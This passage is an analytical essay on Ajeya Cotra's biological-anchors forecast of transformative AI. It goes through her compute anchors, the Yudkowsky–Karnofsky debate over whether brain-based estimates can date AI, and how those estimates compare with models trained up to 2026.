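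The data requirement is another extrapolation. Theoretical results suggested that the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so that α = 1. Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues implied 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, while a study of a wider range of tasks implied 1.39. Cotra settled on 0.8 and, in one of her worked examples, set K at 1,700. With these values, a model that needs about 8.8 subjective hours (3.2 × 10⁴ seconds) to learn from each example requires

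1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples

10¹⁶ × (3.2 × 10⁴) × (6.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Her median for this case is 3 × 10³⁴, about a seventh of that. In his summary, Shah assumes only 10¹³ examples and gets 3 × 10³³, a tenth of her median. He suspected his figure was lower because he multiplied single central values, whereas she combined whole probability distributions. These discrepancies move the final date by only two or three years.

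The horizon matters more. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. She divided this range into three, and each part became a separate estimate, or anchor:

- The short-horizon anchor covers 1 to 1,000 seconds and has a median of 10³¹ FLOP.
- The medium-horizon anchor runs from 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) to a million seconds (12 days), with a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.
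- The long-horizon anchor extends to a billion seconds (32 years), with a median of 10³⁸ FLOP.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how much experience machines needed to learn. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft*, had played for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while a professional player trains for a few years. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and she doubted that researchers could write a training algorithm that good. They might instead use an ordinary algorithm to train a model to learn efficiently, an approach called meta-learning.

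Natural selection seems to have done something similar when it produced animals that learn well, selecting among them over generations lasting months or years. If engineers also had to watch a model learn for that long to tell whether it learned better than a slightly different one, H would be very large.

No one had yet trained a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person, and Cotra checked whether her formula could explain this. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee and a mouse in size. Training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices, which was more than anyone was likely to pay for a demonstration. (Her printed formula uses 10¹¹ parameters, which would give almost twenty times as much computation, but her total matches the 3 × 10⁹ parameters in her text.) The absence of such a model was therefore consistent with her framework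 but gave it little support.

There are also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. Parents praise a child for brushing their teeth without waiting twenty years to see whether it helped, and human trainers could likewise reward a model for steps they expect to help later. A long piece of reasoning may consist of short steps that a model can learn separately. OpenAI's program for the game *Dota* became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty minutes, because its fast tactics made up for a mediocre overall strategy.

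If a model needs a mixture of short and long examples, their average length depends heavily on the mix. In Cotra's example, horizons range from one second to a billion seconds in tenfold steps, and each step in turn, starting with the shortest, gets a fixed share of the remaining examples. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody had a way to measure this share for transformative AI. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the technical reviewers considered the treatment of task length the most contentious part of the analysis, and that some thought Cotra's horizons were too long.

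### The lifetime anchor

It is possible to avoid the question of horizons by counting the computation that a person's own brain does while growing up. Cotra assumed that people take about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach their peak productivity. The calculation is then

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is the simplest of her anchors and the closest to the brain, but she raised its estimate in two stages. Its median in her model is about 10²⁸, ten thousand times the original figure.

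In the first stage Cotra multiplied the estimate by about a thousand, a figure she described as somewhat arbitrary. Existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3's training text amounts to about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. A model that needs ten times the brain's FLOP/s also has more parameters and therefore needs more data, so its training computation rises by more than ten times. Babies may also start with some knowledge that a network would have to learn, such as a rough grasp of faces or of how objects move. Finally, Christiano's comparison suggested that human technology lags furthest behind nature in manufacturing, by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, and Cotra thought that childhood was more like manufacturing a brain than running one from day to day.

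The second stage was based on the cost of training. The AlphaStar training run had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If two or three times that sum would have been enough to train transformative AI, some company would probably have spent it already. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions toward the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

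Both corrections are reasonable, but neither is based on the brain. The biological calculation gives 10²⁴, and GPT-3 had already used about a third of that. The forecast is ten thousand times higher than the calculation because of how inefficiently machines learned in 2020 and what companies had not yet built. Even with these corrections, Cotra thought the anchor was probably wrong and gave it a weight of 5%.

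### The genome and evolution anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil had noticed how little information the human genome contains, and Cotra based an anchor on this fact. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, so she supposed that a transformative model might need only 750 million trained parameters, even though it would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Evolution selected genomes by how whole lives turned out, so she set the horizon at 1 to 32 years. Her median estimate of the training computation is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which is lower than for the medium-horizon anchor even though the horizon is much longer.

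She doubted that engineers could soon design such a network. Existing networks performed at most about a hundred FLOP per parameter each time they ran, while this one would have to perform millions. Building it would probably require learning how the genome directs the growth of a brain or finding an equally good substitute, which brings back part of the blueprint argument. The video-game example also counts against this anchor. A mouse's genome is about as large as ours, so if the genome determined how much training a good learner needs, someone could have spent $2 million to $3 million to train a model to master new games, but nobody had.

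Cotra found it more plausible to use the genome as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long tasks. This interpretation requires less of engineers, but it makes the genome anchor a variation on the neural-network calculation. She gave the anchor a weight of 10%.

The evolution anchor assumes that researchers would have to do as much computation as natural selection did. Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Most animals in that time were tiny. Cotra assumed an average population of 10²¹, each with the nervous system of a small worm and performing 10⁴ FLOP/s. The total is

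10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

By this calculation, the AlphaStar training run amounts to a fraction of a second of evolution. If researchers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like small jellyfish. Unlike evolution, researchers can also choose the population size and use a much cleaner measure of success than survival. For these reasons, Cotra thought that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would very probably be enough, and treated the anchor almost as an upper bound.

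### Weighing the anchors

Cotra then gave each anchor a probability of best describing the minimum computation needed with 2020 algorithms. She thought there was an 80% chance that the amount in the long-horizon anchor or less would be enough, and a 90% chance for the evolution anchor, leaving a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low. The table shows separately what each anchor takes from biology and what it assumes about machine learning.

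| Anchor | Taken from biology | Assumed about how AI learns | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's FLOP/s and the length of a childhood | Training takes about 1,000 times as much computation as growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | Parameters and data grow as in existing networks, and feedback comes within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's FLOP/s, the size of the genome and the length of a generation | A network with very few parameters follows the same data trend | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
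| Medium horizon | The brain's FLOP/s | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain's FLOP/s and the length of a generation | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The number of animals, their FLOP/s and the time since the first neurons | Training is about as efficient as natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

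The three horizon anchors carry 65% of the weight, and from the brain they mainly take its FLOP/s. The rest of the calculation depends on how networks scale and how soon they get useful feedback. The weights are opinions, as Cotra said, and she could see how someone might assign a probability as low as a third to the long-horizon anchor or one that requires less computation.

Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the training compute, across all the anchors, spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Part of this range comes from Carlsmith's uncertainty about the brain's FLOP/s, which has a more than proportional effect on training compute. If the brain's FLOP/s were ten times higher, the model would need ten times the run-time compute and ten times the parameters. With α = 0.8, it would also need about six times as many examples, so training compute would rise about 63-fold. Across Carlsmith's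 whole range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, training compute would rise by more than seven orders of magnitude, compared with nine across the full range of horizons.

### From computation to a date

In the remaining steps, which do not use the brain, Cotra compared the training compute required in each year with the amount the richest developer could buy. That amount depends on hardware prices and the developer's budget. Shah's summary in *Draft report on AI timelines* gives Cotra's assumptions.

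Cotra assumed that hardware would halve in price every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would grow from a few million dollars in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economic output. She based this ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggested that a government could spend about 0.75% of national output for four years.

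Better algorithms would also reduce the computation required. OpenAI had found that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved every 16 months. Researchers had been competing directly on that task, and Cotra expected slower progress toward a model that nobody could yet test. She assumed that the computation required would halve every two to three years, until it had fallen by a factor of between 10 and 100,000. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that she underestimated the growth of effective compute, the combined gain from more computation and better algorithms.

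A simplified version with constant rates of change shows how the date is calculated. One dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, by a figure Cotra called optimistic, so at her rate of improvement it would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. A budget of $1 billion would then pay for 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 to 7.5 × 10³³ in 2025, which is still about 19 million times what that budget would buy. If algorithms keep halving the requirement every two and a half years, the trends in computing prices, spending and algorithms together shrink the gap by a factor of about 2.5 each year and close it around 2044. For the short-horizon anchor, the same calculation gives about 2035.

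The full model gives a later median, partly because its trends flatten as they approach their limits and partly because Cotra assumed there would be no transformative AI this century if all six anchors were too low. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. The last figure could not have exceeded 90%, because Cotra had set aside 10% for the case in which all six anchors were too low. Epoch AI's summary gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15% and the long-horizon anchor 20%, the reverse of the weights in Cotra's text.

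These are the chances that someone can afford the training run. To build transformative AI, developers also need data, suitable training environments and a way to make the system reliable, and regulation or a catastrophe could stop them. On the other hand, they might not need a single huge model. Several specialised systems could transform the economy together, or one model might be far better than people at some jobs and worse at others. Cotra thought her model probably overstated the chances for the next few years and understated them for later decades. She guessed that these effects roughly cancelled out around the middle of the century and rounded her median to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

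Open Philanthropy cared less about the median than about the next ten to twenty years, because a substantial chance of transformative AI in that period would justify spending more on its risks. In 2016 Karnofsky, who helped to run the organisation, had put the probability at 10% or more by 2036. Cotra recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model gave about 15%, and that its results were close to her overall view at the time. This agreement is weak support for either number, because Cotra had chosen the weights and the horizons by judgement and had already lowered the probability of any amount of computation that seemed implausibly small.

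## The dispute over whether the brain's computation says anything about AI dates, 2021–2022

Cotra published her report as a draft for comment. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked its whole method in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, arguing that no estimate of the brain's computation, however careful, could give a date for human-level AI. Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy the same month, and the argument continued in blog posts and comment threads through 2022.

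### Three factors and one graph

Yudkowsky wrote his essay as a series of conversations, most of them imaginary, with Moravec, an unnamed forecaster who adds up the computation of evolution, and Open Philanthropy. Without the dialogue, the argument runs as follows:

1. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge.
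2. Forecasters can graph the available computing power. They have no good measure of knowledge, and know almost nothing about how much computing power each level of it requires.
3. Ignorance of any one of these factors is enough to spoil the date.
4. The brain cannot supply the missing figure, because it shows only what evolution's design uses, and engineers' designs will use computation very differently.
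5. An estimate of the brain's computation therefore says very little about when human-level AI will arrive.
6. Knowledge accumulates and developers look for cheaper methods, so an estimate based on present methods will probably be too high, and the date too late.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with a joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if this law were exact, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

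The third step is too strong, because a forecaster can tolerate some ignorance when computing power grows exponentially. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec makes this point, saying that even if his estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date shifts by only ten years. Yudkowsky answers that Moravec has no grounds for thinking the error is that small, or that the true figure is as likely to be above his estimate as below it. The disagreement is therefore about how much the computation AI needs could differ from the computation a brain uses.

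History supports Yudkowsky on this point. When Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, chess programmers wrote search programs and ran them without a long training phase. Yudkowsky also cites the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 models because researchers had no standard way to get better results by using the same computation for one large model. How much a given amount of computation can achieve depends on the methods of the time, and no one could have learned that by measuring a brain.

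### The 20-watt argument

Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computation is no better a guide to human-level AI than its energy use, because machines will differ from brains as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI must also run on 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. He says the inference from energy only looks sillier because people know how cells burn food and how chips use electricity, but don't know how a brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will.

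In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky says he would take an estimate based on watts seriously in a world where AI got steadily better as it used more power, not counting waste. In that world, machines would have begun to recognise images and speech as their power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and would have shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use. There would also be no better measure available. He thinks the equivalent conditions hold for computation.

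The first condition shows the main weakness in Yudkowsky's analogy. If a developer trains the same network on two kinds of chip that do identical arithmetic, but one uses half as much energy, the finished networks will be identical. If the developer instead halves the number of operations, the network has to be smaller or learn from less text, and the scaling laws predict a higher loss. Energy affects what a network learns only through the operations it powers. The PDP-10 that Moravec worked on in the 1970s already drew far more than the brain's 20 watts, so a forecast based on wattage would already have been wrong by then.

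Karnofsky's insect condition is harder to check. Yudkowsky says that if human-level AI were easy to build once computers matched the brain, supercomputers should already be better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. Cotra had judged AlphaStar about as impressive as a honeybee, which she estimated has similar computing power. Scott Alexander (2022), in the blog essay *Biological Anchors*, questioned how the two could be compared, since playing *StarCraft* is so different from what a honeybee does.

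The reply to the 20-watt argument therefore shows that computation matters for learning, but not that AI will need about as much of it as a brain uses. The scaling laws describe one family of networks, and another kind of program could reach the same ability with far more or far less computation.

### A mind with fewer operations than a brain

Yudkowsky rejects the brain as a benchmark, and he does not defend it as a blueprint either. One of his characters suggests that general intelligence might require simulating the brain one neurotransmitter (signalling chemical) at a time. Yudkowsky replies that copying a particular person might require such detail, but that it is absurd to think intelligence in general does. His reference point is an imaginary "Textbook from the Future" that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Such a computer ran at roughly 100 MIPS, a millionth of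 Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain.

Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind that matches a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that the brain recognises things in no more than 100 successive steps. A chip can perform about a billion successive steps a second. A fast machine can do parallel tasks one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always do successive steps at the same time, because each step may depend on the result of the one before. Exact circuits can also imitate noisy ones with less computation than noisy ones need to imitate exact ones. He also points out that the brain's computation uses about half a million times as much energy as the physical minimum.

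The argument about successive steps is sound, but it doesn't show how much of intelligence consists of tasks that benefit from them. The main AI systems of the time ran on graphics processors, which get their speed from doing many operations at once. The argument about energy is weaker, because a brain could waste energy on each operation without performing more operations than it needs. Yudkowsky's own 20-watt argument depends on distinguishing energy use from computation.

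His conclusion may still be right, and it doesn't contradict Carlsmith, who estimated how much computation would be enough, not the minimum needed. They disagree about whether knowing a sufficient amount helps to forecast when AI will arrive.

### Whether the estimate errs toward late dates

Around 2006, by Yudkowsky's account, someone on the internet calculated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky thought the figure absurdly high. He saw repeating evolution as an approach for people with no idea how to design a mind, and expected researchers to find a method that needed less computation. He did not foresee that they would train large networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error.

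He made the same objection to Cotra's estimate. For readers who insist on biological numbers, he suggested a scale running from the computation used by evolution down to the computation needed to run a single brain. As researchers learn more, the computation they need falls from the first figure toward the second. Gradient descent had already reduced it by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected further reductions.

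Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms by halving the computation required every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that a steady rate of improvement can't represent a change of method. He calculated that, at her rate, researchers with the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match any AI result of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computation, and to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times as much as DeepMind's AlphaGo used. In 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

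Cotra replied in a comment that her estimate for a given year assumes a large team of good researchers who start with that year's techniques, have a few years to work, and can buy as much computation as they want. She thought such a team could have matched a GPT model a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more. This assumption makes her rate of improvement more plausible but almost impossible to test, because a team with five years to work might invent the later method itself, and her model would then count that invention as a saving in computation.

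Yudkowsky's sixth step also conflicts with his fifth. His imaginary Open Philanthropy points out that if its method would never produce human-level AI, its estimate is not an upper limit, and Yudkowsky can't know that the estimate is too high. He concedes that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He thinks that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about dates and, for other reasons, that AI will come sooner than Cotra's median. Alexander notes that Moravec erred in the opposite direction, by expecting AI too early. A new approach could need more computation than the old one, as deep learning did.

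In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman, who had written with Bostrom on evolutionary arguments in 2012, defended the emphasis on hardware. He wrote that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing power probably explained more of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers still produces new ideas. She asked whether alpha-beta search, a standard method in older chess programs, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computation.

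Mark Xu answered that every algorithm benefits from more computation up to some level and very little beyond it. In his view, new algorithms mainly raise that level, and researchers tend to find them soon after the computation becomes available. If he is right, Yudkowsky's three factors are not independent, and a graph of hardware also gives some information about knowledge. Kosoy doubted that performance would keep following a smooth curve as one algorithm replaced another.

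Paul Christiano's chess comparison supports both sides. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning the 1995 computer championship by a factor of far more than 1,000, and modern algorithms by a factor of about 50, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. But almost no amount of hardware would have brought the 1995 programs up to the standard of 2015, which depended more on better algorithms. The second comparison is closer to the forecaster's problem because human-level AI is a future standard.

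### Karnofsky's bound

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra did not make. Her model estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, without assuming that developers will take it. If they find a cheaper route, AI will come earlier. The date is therefore a soft upper bound, so it would be somewhat surprising if AI took longer. Cotra had written much the same in her report, though she treated the result as a central estimate because other considerations pointed toward later dates.

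Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, says that transformative AI almost certainly won't be built in the way the model describes. He expected narrow systems to make money first and to attract investment and data. They would gradually take on broader work, with better designs as well as more computation, until some combination of them could automate much of science. He used the model to judge which probabilities were reasonable:

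| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

He reasoned that by 2060 developers would be able to afford almost any training run Cotra thought might be necessary, and would have had 40 years to solve other problems. He would be "mildly surprised" if they had still not succeeded. He normally translates that phrase into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he reduced it to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof.

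The 20-watt argument doesn't refute this bound, because a very large supply of computation could be enough for AI even if AI used it quite differently from a brain. Watts don't give a similar bound, because extra electricity doesn't improve a program unless it powers extra operations. But the bound holds only if some method can turn the computation into human-level ability, and Yudkowsky doubted that there was one. He suspected that a GPT design enlarged to the size of Cotra's human-sized model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT, with decades of further innovation, would probably work.

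This dispute is about machine learning, and the brain's FLOP/s can't settle it. Karnofsky's bound uses the brain only to estimate what size of model should be large enough. The rest of the argument depends on whether networks keep learning as they grow and whether developers can give them suitable tasks.

Yudkowsky's doubt also applies to the evolution anchor, even though evolution has already worked. Jennifer Lin, in *Biological Anchors External Review*, points out that researchers would first have to specify a set of possible designs that contains a workable one and that they can search efficiently. Nobody knows how to do this. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that simulating evolution would also require computation for the environment. Cotra had argued that this amount should be manageable, because running a video game takes roughly as much computation as running a program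 that plays it. But that comparison may not hold for a world rich enough to reward intelligence.

Data could be another obstacle. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that developers might lack suitable data and training environments for the hardest tasks, and that Cotra's report hardly dealt with the problem. Another commenter answered that a company spending $10 billion on computation could spend a tenth as much on data, enough to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years. That much money would buy many examples and training environments, but it may not help with tasks that take years to judge.

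The bound is therefore useful only to someone who already thinks a known method would probably work at a large enough scale. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls the report the most useful and comprehensive the commenter had seen, but doubts that the report's arguments should make anyone much less uncertain about the date.

### The trends behind the biology

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought the biology distracted from the assumptions that produced the date. According to Alexander's summary in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Nostalgebraist thought Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue and computation would keep getting cheaper. If computation gets cheap enough, developers can eventually afford the amount any of the anchors calls for, even the amount needed to repeat evolution.

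Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. She had said she had thought less about algorithmic progress than about the other three main components of her model. Her forecast for it relied mainly on one study of image recognition.

Alexander replied in 2026 that the model assumes continued hardware progress just as it assumes that no meteor will hit the Earth. But forecasters disagree about the price of computation far more than they do about meteors. The simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor gave a date of about 2044. If prices stop falling in 2025 but algorithms and spending continue on Cotra's trends, with spending limited to 1% of an American economy that grows by 3% a year, the date moves to about 2062. Stopping algorithmic progress in 2025 instead has the same effect, because in this version algorithms and hardware improve at the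 same rate. If the brain's FLOP/s is ten times higher than Carlsmith estimated, training takes about 63 times as much computation, but the date is only seven years later.

Nostalgebraist was therefore right that the trends deserved at least as much attention as the brain. But the anchors still have some effect on the forecast dates, because they determine how far the trends have to continue.

### Alexander's assessment in 2022

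In a 2022 essay, Alexander explained Yudkowsky's side by imagining a Victorian scientist trying to predict the first spaceship. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that a ship will too once it is as large as the Moon. In 1858 the largest ship, the *Great Eastern*, was about 200 metres long, and he estimates that ships double in length every 18 years. Ships would need 10.8 doublings to reach 350,000 metres, the figure used for the Moon, which would take until 2052, the median year in Cotra's model. Alexander admitted that he had fudged the numbers to get that year, using a figure for the Moon that is about ten times too small.

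The story shows how an exact-looking date can come from an irrelevant quantity. But it has the same weakness as the 20-watt argument, because larger networks had become better at translation, arithmetic and answering questions, while building longer ships had brought nobody closer to space.

One reason Yudkowsky distrusted a date around 2050 was Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's joke that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra, writing in 2020, had rounded her median to 2050. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit Platt's law less well than Yudkowsky implied. Matthew Barnett then fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, and the line predicted a wait longer than 30 years. When he left out forecasts for dates after 2100, the fit to Platt's law improved, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

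Alexander was uneasy for a similar reason. Four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050, although they started from very different quantities. The median forecast was 2052 on the forecasting site Metaculus and 2062 in a survey of AI experts. The agreement could mean that several methods were correct, or that forecasters had adjusted their guesses until the answer sounded reasonable.

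He also tried some of his own assumptions in Cotra's spreadsheet, changing the weights, cutting maximum spending to a tenth of hers, slowing the fall in hardware prices and speeding up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is weaker evidence that the forecast is stable than it seems, because the faster algorithms partly offset the slower hardware progress and lower spending.

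Alexander gave the report a little credit, writing, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it." He was persuaded by Christiano's argument, based on a comparison of natural and artificial devices, that technology usually comes within a few orders of magnitude of nature, and by Shulman's argument that researchers find new methods once they have enough computation. But the report's dates were so close to what he already believed that he saw little to change. He also couldn't adopt Yudkowsky's forecast, because Yudkowsky had not given one in numbers.

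### What each side expected by 2026

Cotra's and Karnofsky's view implied that the next five years should bring larger training runs and more capable models, and that this would not need a new kind of AI. It also implied that transformative AI was possible in that time but unlikely. Karnofsky thought a radically new approach was possible, but he did not confidently expect one to dominate AI by 2040. Shulman's and Xu's view implied that if existing networks stopped benefiting from more computation, researchers would soon find others that did.

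Yudkowsky refused to name a median year because he thought doing so would make his judgement worse. He admitted that his behaviour implied a date well before 2050. Alexander mentions that Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Yudkowsky wrote that AI arriving in 2025 might come by a route that some researchers already knew, but that AI arriving in 2040 would come by one that Open Philanthropy did not know how to take. He told Open Philanthropy that a model good enough to produce a date like 2050 should also produce bold predictions about the near future. He made few such predictions himself, apart from suspecting that progress with the GPT design would soon level off.

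The two sides could test that suspicion. If larger versions of GPT kept improving well past the level Yudkowsky expected of GPT-4, his main reason for doubting Karnofsky's bound would be wrong. If several years of much larger training runs brought little improvement, and no other method took over, the bound would lose its support. Transformative AI arriving early would not settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky expected that and an upper bound allows it.

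## How the brain-based estimates compare with AI systems up to 2026

If Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain is right, by 2025 AI companies were training models with hundreds of times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. These models could write working software, but nobody had built transformative AI. Developments since Cotra's report therefore provide a partial test of the brain figures and a better test of the trends she combined with them.

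### Training compute and a human childhood

Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, and her corrections raise its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. The table compares both figures with Epoch AI's estimates for four models.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁴ | Compared with 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | About a third | 1/30,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times | 1/500 |
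| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times | 1/20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | About 4 times | 1/2,600 |

Shah cites the estimate for the DeepSeek model. The leading closed models of 2026 seem to have no published estimates, so the table stops in 2025.

GPT-4 could pass exams and write short programs, but it could not take over an ordinary office job. So 10²⁴ FLOP, or even twenty times that, was not enough for human-level AI with the methods of 2023. Better methods might still get there with 10²⁴, since a growing brain apparently does. But a forecaster who expected human-level AI as soon as training runs reached the raw figure of 10²⁴ would have been wrong, and Cotra had already corrected for this.

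The DeepSeek model took about a fifth of GPT-4's computation, yet it is much better at mathematics and programming. A FLOP in 2025 therefore bought more ability than a FLOP in 2020, and Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020. To compare like with like, forecasters use effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. Epoch AI's usual figure for that gain is a factor of three per year, or 3⁵ = 243 over five years. Grok 4's effective compute is then

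5 × 10²⁶ × 243 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This is twelve times the lifetime anchor's median. Estimates of slower algorithmic progress put Grok 4 closer to the median. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation might affect the economy, cites studies in which the computation needed for a given result halved every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, Grok 4's effective compute is between 7 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

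Developers have therefore probably also reached the corrected lifetime figure, but the world economy has not begun to double every two and a half years. This counts against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra weighted at only 5%. It doesn't rule the anchor out, because the anchor put half of its probability on amounts of computation above the median, and researchers measured the efficiency gains on much narrower tasks than transforming an economy.

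### Run-time compute and a working brain

The companies with the strongest models don't publish their size, so a run-time comparison has to use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, uses 49 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter and 100 tokens per second, it needs

2 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × 100 ≈ 10¹³ FLOP/s

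At 100 tokens per second, the model needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is 1% of Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ and the bottom of his range. The chosen speed is roughly thirty times as fast as a person talks. At the pace of speech, the model would need only about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

A brain performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, by Carlsmith's figure. With the same amount of computation, Mistral Large 4 could write about 37 million tokens, far more than a person could write in a year. So something other than a shortage of run-time compute stops such a model from doing a person's job.

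Some 2026 models are more capable than Mistral Large 4, but even a leading model with ten times as many active parameters would need only a tenth of the brain figure at the same speed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that one leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also the continuing failure of AI systems to run a business well.

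These results are consistent with Carlsmith's claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, but they give less support to using his figure to predict the size of useful models. Cotra's central calculation assumed a transformative model with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly 6,000 times as many as Mistral Large 4 uses for each token. The difference may be partly because a brain also sees, moves a body and keeps learning throughout life. Nobody knows how much of its computation goes to the work that language models do.

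Mistral keeps the computation low with a design called mixture-of-experts. Much of the network is divided into many smaller networks called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The whole network has to fit in memory, but the experts that aren't chosen do no arithmetic. GPT-3 had no router and used all 175 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needed more than three times as much computation per token as Mistral Large 4, a far better model.

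In 2021 Yudkowsky mentioned mixture-of-experts as a method that might need less compute, and it is now common. He was right that developers would look for such savings, but this one was modest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that DeepSeek's highly optimised version of mixture-of-experts improves efficiency about threefold, which is one year of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's estimated rate.

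### Cotra's trends against the record

Cotra's assumptions about hardware prices and spending imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast is impressive because she had to predict how much more companies would be willing to spend.

Her forecast of algorithmic progress was much less accurate. In his February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander blames this for most of the error in her predicted date. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows about fourfold at the 30% rate and 243-fold at the 200% rate.

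Part of the error arose because she assumed slower progress than the image-recognition study she relied on had found. The study's rate would have given a factor of 13 in five years.

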